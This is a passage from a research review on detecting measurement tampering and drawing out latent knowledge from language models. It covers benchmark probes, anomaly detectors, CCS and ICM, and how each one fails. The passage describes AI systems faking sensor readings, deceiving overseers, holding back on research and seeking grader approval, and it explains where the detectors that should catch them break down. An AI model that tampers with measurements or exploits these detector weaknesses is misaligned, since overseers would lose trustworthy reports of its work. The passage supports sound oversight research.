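| Exclusion fine-tuning | all-positive readings and the rest, leaving out untrusted successes | the link between tampering and the aggregate may decay |

Fine-tuning means further training of the whole network. The two fine-tuning methods at the top of the table are the simple baselines.

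The evidence probe relies on tampering being fragile. In the diamond data, it learns to separate the 3,000 programs whose measurements disagree from the 5,000 trusted programs, without using the other 17,000. It could learn only to detect disagreement between measurements, and would then miss complete tampering, which leaves them in agreement. The method works only if the predictor represents partial and complete tampering similarly and the probe learns what the two have in common.

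The dirtiness probe is closer to ordinary anomaly detection, but it reads the model's activity at the point where the model predicts the aggregate. This should make it more sensitive to strange features that affect the readings than to strange features in general.

Concept erasure removes one direction from the model's internal activity. Let **z** be the list of numbers that describes this activity. Average it over the untrusted examples with all-positive readings, subtract the average over the other untrusted examples, and scale the result to length 1 to get **n**. The method replaces **z** with

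**z** − (**z** · **n**) **n**

and then trains a probe on the trusted set.

A simplified model with two numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the first is 1 when all the readings are positive, the second is 1 when the diamond is safe, and each is otherwise 0. In the diamond data, 80% of the untrusted examples with all-positive readings are real, so **n** points along (1, 0.8). Removing **n** leaves only the direction (−0.8, 1). Along it, a real positive scores −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, a failure scores 0 and a fake scores −0.8. From the trusted set, the probe learns that higher scores mean success, so it ranks the fake lowest. If fakes were rare, a real positive would score close to 0 and the trusted set would give the probe almost no signal. This fits a finding by Roger and colleagues that erasure beat the other methods when fakes were common relative to real successes.

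### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning relies on the predictor working out the truth once and using it for every measurement. Let s mean that the diamond is safe and tᵢ that someone has tampered with sensor i. Measurement i is positive if s or tᵢ holds. All three are positive if

s, or (t₁ and t₂ and t₃).

The method keeps training the individual predictions on all the data, but trains the aggregate only on trusted examples and on untrusted examples with at least one negative reading. In these examples, "all readings are positive" is true almost exactly when s is true, so s alone is enough to predict the aggregate. Nothing in the further training maintains the link from t₁, t₂ and t₃ to the aggregate, and it may decay. (One sentence in the paper describes leaving out the negative examples instead, but the formula and the appendix leave out the positive ones.)

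This depends on how the predictor computes the aggregate. If it first works out each reading and then checks that all three are positive, the further training uses every part of that calculation and so does not favour dropping any of it. The detector would then still accept fakes.

The method scored 0.89 on the diamonds, but Roger and colleagues doubt that shared computation is the reason. When they dropped the individual predictions and trained only the aggregate on the same selection of examples, the score was 0.90. Training on individual measurements was supposed to keep s in use on difficult examples, so removing it should have lowered the score.

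### How well the detectors worked

The evidence probe was the best method on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Detection methods | Simple baselines | Probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | evidence probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 | clearly worse | better than all of them |
| Stories | evidence probe best, then dirtiness and erasure | near chance or below it | almost perfect |
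| Rewritten texts | evidence probe best | somewhat worse | much better |
| Functions | none beat the baselines | best available | low, but well above the baselines |

For the diamonds dataset, Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to the probe trained on true labels, and in another that none did.

Using a detector requires a cut-off score. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores on the diamonds, treated the lower one as the fakes and chose a cut-off meant to let 5% of them through. The evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. If the scores of real and fake cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that caught 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real successes.

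On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted data scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fakes above real successes. They had learned a feature that indicated success in the trusted set but indicated fakes on the harder stories. Their training labels were all correct, so the failure shows the problem with labels from ordinary conditions.

The evidence probe failed on another version of the stories, in which the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor's checks would conflict and whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe then seemed to learn "the auditor will find evidence of tampering", which is a downstream event, instead of "there is tampering". The two concepts differ in a perfect fake, which leaves the auditor nothing to find. Some versions of the method that trained the whole model from scratch still scored between 0.90 and 0.95,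 so the failure may come from the predictor's earlier training, which made the auditor's findings prominent.

### Structural signs of tampering

Roger and colleagues give two reasons, both from discussions with ARC, why tampering might be easier to detect than other things a model knows and people don't. The first is that tampering is fragile, since a failed attempt can leave conflicting readings. Christiano helped devise the evidence probe and exclusion fine-tuning.

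The second is that the measurements agree for a different reason when they are fake. The paper describes an imaginary robot, Rob, who understands how the predictor works on trusted examples but knows nothing else. Rob follows the calculation behind the first measurement and then guesses the others. For a real success, Rob recognises the step that computes whether there is a diamond, and expects the other measurements to be positive too. For a fake, the calculation is unfamiliar, and Rob can't tell what the others will be. ARC's ε rule is meant to distinguish the two cases without needing Rob.

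The datasets differ in how well they reproduce these features.

| Dataset | Failed tampering leaves evidence | Readings agree because of a shared fact |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | yes, but less realistically | yes |
| Stories | yes | yes |
| Rewritten texts | no | yes |
| Functions | no | unclear |

In the last two, measurements can disagree for innocent reasons. An honest programmer's function may pass four tests and fail the fifth. A predictor could forecast this by checking the lines of code each test runs, without working out whether the function is correct.

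The detectors did best on the two datasets with both features, as the theory would suggest. But there were only four datasets, and the predictors were also much weaker on the other two. The evidence probe even beat the baselines on the rewritten texts, where disagreement is not evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the failures came from the methods or from unrealistic data, and they expected their methods to fail badly in some important real cases.

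Training could also leave the evidence probe without the examples it needs. If training penalises conflicting readings, the AI will produce many real successes, perhaps many perfect fakes, and very few partial fakes. The researchers suggest that people could stage partial tampering by hand, which may be possible even where a complete fake is too difficult. Alternatively, developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for conflicts and collect its tampering attempts in a safer environment.

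### Learning several concepts from the same labels

Machine-learning researchers call a misleading feature that happens to match the labels a *spurious correlation*. Many remedies need examples in which the feature does not match the label, and the trusted set in a tampering problem has none. The experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) use invariant risk minimisation, which trains on two labelled groups of data where the misleading feature predicts the label to different degrees. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) concerns models that learn from comparisons between two answers. More comparisons of the usual kind do not remove such a model's reliance on a misleading feature, but adding "ties", pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that feature, helps.

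Another approach is to learn more than one of the concepts that fit the labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) describes a method called DivDis, in which one network has several outputs, or *heads*. Each head learns to reproduce the labels. Training also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled examples from the new conditions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. People then use a few labels from the new conditions to choose the best head.

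An appendix to the 2022 version of *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives a number of labels that is enough for this choice. With N heads, a gap Δ between the error rates of the best and second-best heads, and a permitted chance δ of choosing wrongly, it is

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

Suppose one of two heads has learned "the diamond is safe" and the other "all the readings are positive", and they differ only on the 10% of examples that are fakes. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the formula gives 2 × (ln 4 − ln 0.05) / 0.1² = 876 random labels. A single correct label would be enough if it came from an example on which the heads disagree, but at the vault those examples are the convincing fakes, which people can't label.

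People who know what the rival concepts are may be able to choose between the heads without labels. An AI optimizing for good readings has no reason to fake a failure. If one head predicts "success" and the other predicts "failure" for an example with perfect readings, the second head is the better candidate for the target concept.

### Selective disagreement

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, use the name *concept extrapolation* for the task of carrying a concept over to new conditions with labels only from the old ones. They point out that DivDis makes a hidden assumption about how often the rival concepts disagree. In the untrusted diamond data, the diamond is safe in 40% of cases and all the readings are positive in 50%. Two independent variables with these frequencies would disagree in

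0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% of cases.

The actual figure is 10%, so DivDis penalises the correct pair of concepts for agreeing too often. D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree*, pushes models to disagree on all the new data, which is even further from the truth here.

The method of Daniels and colleagues, called ACE, needs only a minimum rate of disagreement. With two heads and a minimum of 10%, it repeats these steps:

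1. Train both heads to reproduce the labels on the trusted examples.
2. For each unlabelled example, calculate the probability that the heads disagree.
3. Select the 10% of examples on which disagreement is most likely.
4. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples, and leave the others alone.

This process enlarges small accidental differences between the heads. The minimum starts at zero and rises during training. The paper proves that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss as long as the minimum does not exceed the true rate. For tampering, ACE encourages disagreement in only one direction, where the readings are positive but the diamond is gone. This also identifies which head to use as a detector.

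In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a network may learn the background instead of the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51% with ordinary training, 68% with DivDis and 71% with ACE.

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE and DivDis on the diamonds and stories without measurements from the untrusted set. The evidence probe, which does use them, still scored highest, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamonds and did much better than the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

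The evidence probe's scores are higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Daniels and colleagues quote from the 2023 work. They suspect small differences between the predictors explain this, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If we assume equal bell curves, the differences in score matter a great deal in practice.

| AUROC | Real successes rejected when the detector catches 95% of fakes |
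|---|---|
| 0.86 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.961 | 20% |
| 0.985 | 8% |

ACE doesn't need conflicting readings, so it could be useful against an AI that never leaves a half-finished fake. But the experiment used a minimum disagreement rate of 10%, which was roughly the actual share of fakes, and an owner wouldn't know this share. If only 1 example in 1,000 were a fake, a 10% minimum would make the heads disagree on at least 99 other examples as well. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, a rule they call somewhat ad hoc.

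The heads can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as the length of a program, while matching every trusted label. Many different concepts can fit the same labels. *DIVERSE* describes a way to alter a trained image classifier, without retraining it, to produce many versions that are as accurate as the original but behave differently. Learning more concepts doesn't guarantee that the right one is among them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a study of methods like DivDis, found that adding more hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of learning algorithm or unlabelled data. Using the second-best choice instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

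Good results on image tests may not carry over either. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), methods that do well on Waterbirds tend to do worse on another test, NICO++. The tampering results are more relevant to the vault, but they cover only two datasets and small models. *CoinRun* (2023), which describes an earlier use of ACE in a video game, expresses the hope that the method could scale to a full solution for AIs that learn the wrong goal, but the tampering results are more modest.

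### Tasks that are hard to measure

All these experiments assume that the measurements are reliable when nobody tampers with them. One critic of the benchmark objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do, and thought the researchers had overstated the value of detecting tampering.

Roger and colleagues had argued that for many tasks it is enough to measure concrete results that appear within about a week. In their example, an AI that operates a power plant might buy and resell electricity instead of generating any, or hack the meters. People could discover either from untampered short-term measurements. Human overseers would still judge the results, and the detector would only have to ensure that the AI had not corrupted the information they saw. For actions too dangerous to try, the overseers could judge the measurements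 that the predictor forecasts.

They also accept that this doesn't cover every case. Suppose an AI does research and people can recognise good work only once it has produced a complete solution. Even a perfect detector of tampering would not reveal that the AI was holding back, because no measurement of its unfinished work would be reliable even without tampering. The critic and the researchers therefore differ mainly about how many important tasks resemble a power plant. For the other tasks, people would need to define the target concept without relying on sensors for it.

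### Planted tampering and a model's own tampering

Planting tampering tests whether a method can find a known fake without learning from labelled fakes. It can also reveal a specific weakness, as the stories with obvious evidence did. Such a failure is informative even in an artificial setting, because a method meant to be reliable should pass easy tests too.

A success is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords in the diamond programs with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before, so the model was probably relying more on patterns in the generated programs than on knowledge of code. The patterns were not specific to particular templates, since the detectors also worked on actions not seen in training. But the same people wrote all the templates, and a capable AI's tampering might not resemble those templates at all.

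The language of the examples can also reveal tampering. In the story about the copied website, the AI says it will make its overseers believe it has met its target. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, warns that probes for deception may react to high-stakes vocabulary or villainous characters. Such probes can also be less accurate on text the model generates itself than on text someone else wrote. The honest hackers in the stories guard against part of this problem, but an AI that plans its own tampering need not describe it in words at all.

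The benchmark also contained no knowledge beyond that of people or other models. GPT-4 supplied the "truth" for the stories, so asking GPT-4 would solve that dataset. Roger and colleagues used smaller models and withheld the answers to imitate a future case in which nobody can get the truth by asking a model. They expected that, when asked, a model with superhuman knowledge would tend to report what people believe.

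Finally, the fakes were fixed in advance, so they were not adapted to evade a detector. Roger and colleagues proposed training an AI by trial and error in a setting that rewards tampering, then lowering its reward when a detector flags tampering. The AI would have to understand tampering well enough to carry it out, and researchers could measure whether it stopped tampering or found fakes that the detector missed.

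## Experiments that look for unusual internal processing in language models

In the tampering benchmark, the predictors were never taught the truth, so a detector could fail because a predictor had not learned it. Other experiments rule out this explanation by training a language model to give correct answers in some contexts and wrong answers in others, then testing whether its internal activity still reveals the correct answer when its output is wrong.

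### Alice answers correctly and Bob follows a faulty rule

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice", and to follow a fixed rule, which sometimes gives the wrong answer, if it contains "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 of these *quirky* models.

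Most of Bob's rules resemble mistakes that a person might make. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Question | Bob's rule | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | yes if it lies east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply another or contradict it? | "contradict" if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" | 86% |
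| Is this sum correct? | yes if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 81% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | yes if the answer appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

Each question also has a difficulty rating. For sums, it depends on the size of the smaller number, and for cities, on how few people live there. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of each set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

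The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activity while it answered Alice's easy questions, using the correct answers as labels, and then tested the probes on Bob's hard questions. The training labels fit two concepts, "this answer is correct" and "the model is about to give this answer", much as the labels in the vault example fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. The two concepts give different labels only on Bob's questions.

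To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues compared it with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The share of the gap recovered is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own questions recovered 98%, so nearly all the information was still present in the model when it answered wrongly.

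The result depends on which of the model's successive layers the probe reads. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers switched to predicting Bob's answers, as would be expected if the model computes the truth first and then selects the character's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe scored nearly as far above 0.5 as the best layer's probe on Alice's easy questions, a rule that needs no labels for Bob's questions. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

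### Measuring how unusual the activity is

A detector of unusual causes has an easier task than a probe for the truth. It doesn't need to find the right answer, only to flag answers that the model reached in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues built one by collecting the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions and recording their averages μ and how they varied together, Σ. For a new question with outputs x, the detector's score is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

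√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This detector measures how far a question is from the average, in units of normal variation. Suppose one output normally varies by about 2 and another, unrelated output by about 0.1. A new question that differs from the average by 2 on the first and by 0.5 on the second has a distance of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, almost entirely because of the second. The best versions of this detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

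EleutherAI, the group behind these experiments, pointed out in a research update that a detector could get a perfect score on that test just by noticing whether "Alice" or "Bob" was in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each name with a group of 16 names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. On most question sets, detection became harder or stayed about the same.

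They tried several kinds of evidence about how the model reached its answer:

- *activations*, the numbers that a layer passes on;
- *attribution*, an estimate of how much the answer would change if part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one;
- *probe shift*, an estimate of how much such a change would disturb a probe trained to predict the model's answer;
- *sparse features*, a translation of the activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once;
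- a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements;
- how far the answer moves when someone rephrases the question to suggest that the answer is no.

The detectors also differed in their scoring rules. One alternative to the Mahalanobis distance, the *local outlier factor*, measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbours. Another, *quantum entropy*, also uses the unlabelled test questions and looks for directions in which they vary more than the trusted questions do. The table gives average AUROCs for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

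| Evidence and scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse features never active on trusted data | not tested | 0.74 |
| Misconception probe | 0.64 | not tested |
| Rephrasing | 0.51 | not tested |
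| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

EleutherAI's update gives somewhat different averages for Mistral, including 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

### No detector worked on every task

Scores differ greatly between tasks, which these averages don't show. The next table covers detectors that used only the trusted examples. "Average" is the mean score over these detectors, and "best" is the highest score any of them reached. An owner without labelled anomalies could not have known in advance which detector would score highest.

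| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

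Some of the detectors' scores are low because there was little to detect. Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions about hemispheres, implication and science. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and detection was poor there too.

Another problem with the science questions was that over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues had not intended this, but it made the easy questions an unrepresentative trusted set. A detector trained on them treats even Alice's normal processing of hard questions as anomalous.

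On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.98 on sentiment but only 0.81 on implication. Attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.96 on implication but 0.43 on sentiment, which is worse than guessing. Simply joining activations and attribution did not improve the results, even though the detectors had different weaknesses. Many of the other detectors made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the two activation detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.97.

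### An unusual context or an unusual reason

ARC wanted to flag outputs that arise for a different reason than usual, even if they look normal. Quirky models allow a direct test because Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy separated Alice from Bob with an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where they agree and 0.96 where they disagree, so it was not merely detecting wrong answers.

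However, the detectors may have been responding to the kind of character in the prompt rather than the reasoning that followed. The results on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) give some reason to suspect this. Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob on this task, yet detectors separated the two groups very well. If the model used nearly the same method for both characters, the detectors must have picked up some other difference.

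None of the detectors did well when the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob was less than 1% of the total variation. ARC's proposal depends on how much of the output an unusual mechanism explains, and a mechanism can determine the output while changing little else. Conversely, Xu's model may have unusual activity when it adds larger numbers than before, even though it uses the same procedure. Measuring distance from normal activity is therefore only a rough substitute for comparing explanations.

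An owner would also have to decide how large a distance should trigger an alarm. Mallen and colleagues avoided this choice by reporting AUROCs, but noted that setting a threshold could be difficult when all the trusted examples are easy, since a detector with a threshold suited to easy questions may reject normal answers to hard ones. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need improvement before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

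### Consistency in place of labels

Truth also has a regularity, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a model using only this regularity. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activity on both, then subtracts the average activity for each ending to reduce the effect of the words "Yes" and "No".

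A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, because it is zero only when at least one probability is zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Both 1 and 0 and the reverse, 0 and 1, give a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever choice was more accurate.

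Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% from asking the models directly and 83.7% from a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of answers from one of the models, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on that model scored 82.1% without those questions and 83.8% with them. This suggested that CCS could find information that a model's answers did not reveal.

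### Why unrelated features are just as consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise the same loss. For example, for the feature "the question has an even number of letters", p⁺ is 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, and p⁻ is 1 − p⁺. The two probabilities sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. For 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) ways to assign yes-or-no answers, and all of them give zero loss.

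The sensors in the theorems on hidden variables can agree because a fact influences both, but here the probe itself can make its probabilities for a statement and its negation agree by basing both on an irrelevant property of the question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice.

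"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS and two other unsupervised methods on prompts about film reviews. The methods classified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to chance when either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting point. In another experiment, each prompt included a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the unsupervised methods had missed information that was present.

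In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, and correct answers about other topics. The other two methods mostly kept giving correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to outlast CCS. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so representing what those people think helps it. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more consistency rules would exclude "Banana", but perhaps not "what a well-informed person believes".

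Experiments on the quirky models suggest a more limited use for CCS. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When they trained it on all the questions without labels, as its inventors had intended, it recovered 15%. They concluded that CCS did not benefit from being unsupervised. Its advantage was that it rarely switched to predicting the model's output, but even this depended on the prompts. In Mistral, varying the prompt style reduced the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

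### Labels that predict one another

Later work asks for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. If D is the set of examples xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, its score is

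U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the examples are two pairs of opposite statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false, but only four in which exactly one statement in each pair is true. Of these, the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless best fits the model's concept of harmlessness, because each of these judgements makes the other easier to predict. The meaning of "harmless" also determines which group of statements is true, which the CCS loss could not do.

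ICM starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a poor set of early labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted models with these labels and compared them with models that used the benchmarks' correct labels or labels from people.

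| Task | ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from people |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

Five people who tried the last task were right 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that the model would not have learned well from their labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. On average, this assistant matched one trained on high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

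Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to the sun. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the method also can't handle long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many examples at once.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. In its account, the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description for someone who already has the pretrained model. This resembles the earlier calculation with 1,000 labels, except that the model supplies the concepts in advance. The theory explains why familiar concepts are easy to draw out, but a model trained on human writing may also make it possible to describe people's mistaken beliefs briefly.

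Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) found that ICM outperformed pretrained models and chatbots at moral judgements on three benchmarks. These benchmarks measure agreement with labels that people can supply, so they don't show whether the method would give correct answers where people are consistently wrong.

### Harder tests in 2026

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correct examples. The examples apparently helped the model recognise the task even when their labels were wrong. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence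 that ICM's more elaborate search helps.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On one dataset, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46%, and without correct labels nobody would have known when to stop. The misconceptions benchmark was also flawed because its consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which claims had to share a label. Four false claims about Europe's largest non-capital city had to be labelled all true or all false, so one obviously false claim could determine the labels of the other three.

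With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues reasoned that larger training runs teach a model new things, and that methods that only draw out existing abilities can't do this.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack three convenient properties of the usual benchmarks. They tested several methods, including CCS, probes trained on labels from an easier task, and the simple method of reusing predictions.

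The usual benchmarks rarely contain a feature more prominent to the model than truth. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They also tried to label statements by politicians and other public figures by factual correctness, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better.

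Benchmarks also tend to have equal numbers of true and false examples, whereas dangerous behaviour should be rare. In one test, the methods had to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method that used this data scored above 0.75. Surprisingly, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the same test with a model of 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

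The last convenience is that every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, on which a good method should be unsure. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as the mathematics. Combining many probes, or combining consistency with labels from an easier task, sometimes helped but was not reliable on any of the three challenges. If people used such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways they could not notice, they might not discover that the method didn't work until it failed badly.

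### When easy labels carry over

How far the successes with easy labels extend depends on the task. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range. The experiments measured how well models perform a task rather than how well probes read a model's activity, but they show that a good result at one level of difficulty doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

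Quirky models make the probe's task easier because their training rewards them for working out the truth whenever Alice is in the prompt. Some of Bob's rules require this too. For example, to recognise a sum whose first digit is one too high, the model needs information about the true sum. That requirement can't fully explain the probes' success, since they also worked on product reviews, where Bob only has to look for positive words. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly and may have left their existing representation of the truth intact. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of every model except the largest, the share of the gap that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%.

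Training might never have rewarded the vault's predictor for representing the diamond separately from the camera image, and the predictor's mistakes would not follow a single rule that researchers had chosen and attached to a name. Canavan and colleagues did not study AIs that deliberately interfere with attempts to read them, and the quirky models were not trained to hide anything from a probe.

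Some newer methods replace linear probes with more capable readers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activity. Its own method trains an additional persona inside the model, and this persona has direct access to the model's internal state. Such readers could reveal facts that no linear probe can find, but their greater flexibility also makes it easier for them to learn something other than the truth. A decoder that answers questions about a model's activity is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and its training examples still have to distinguish what is true from what people would believe.

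## What trained and deployed models do when the label and the goal come apart

The quirky models gave wrong answers because researchers had taught them faulty rules, and researchers also planted the fakes in the tampering benchmark. Ordinary training can also produce a model that does the wrong thing, and then nobody knows in advance what it has learned. It may have learned to pursue the goal its developers intended, to seek the approval of whatever scored its work, or to pursue something else that occurred alongside both in training.

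*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples of models that learned something correlated with what their developers intended. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin usually lay. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over to these environments.

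Developers can detect an agent that has only learned to run to the right simply by moving the coin. It is harder to tell whether a model pursues the intended goal or the grader's approval, because a model that pursues approval does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

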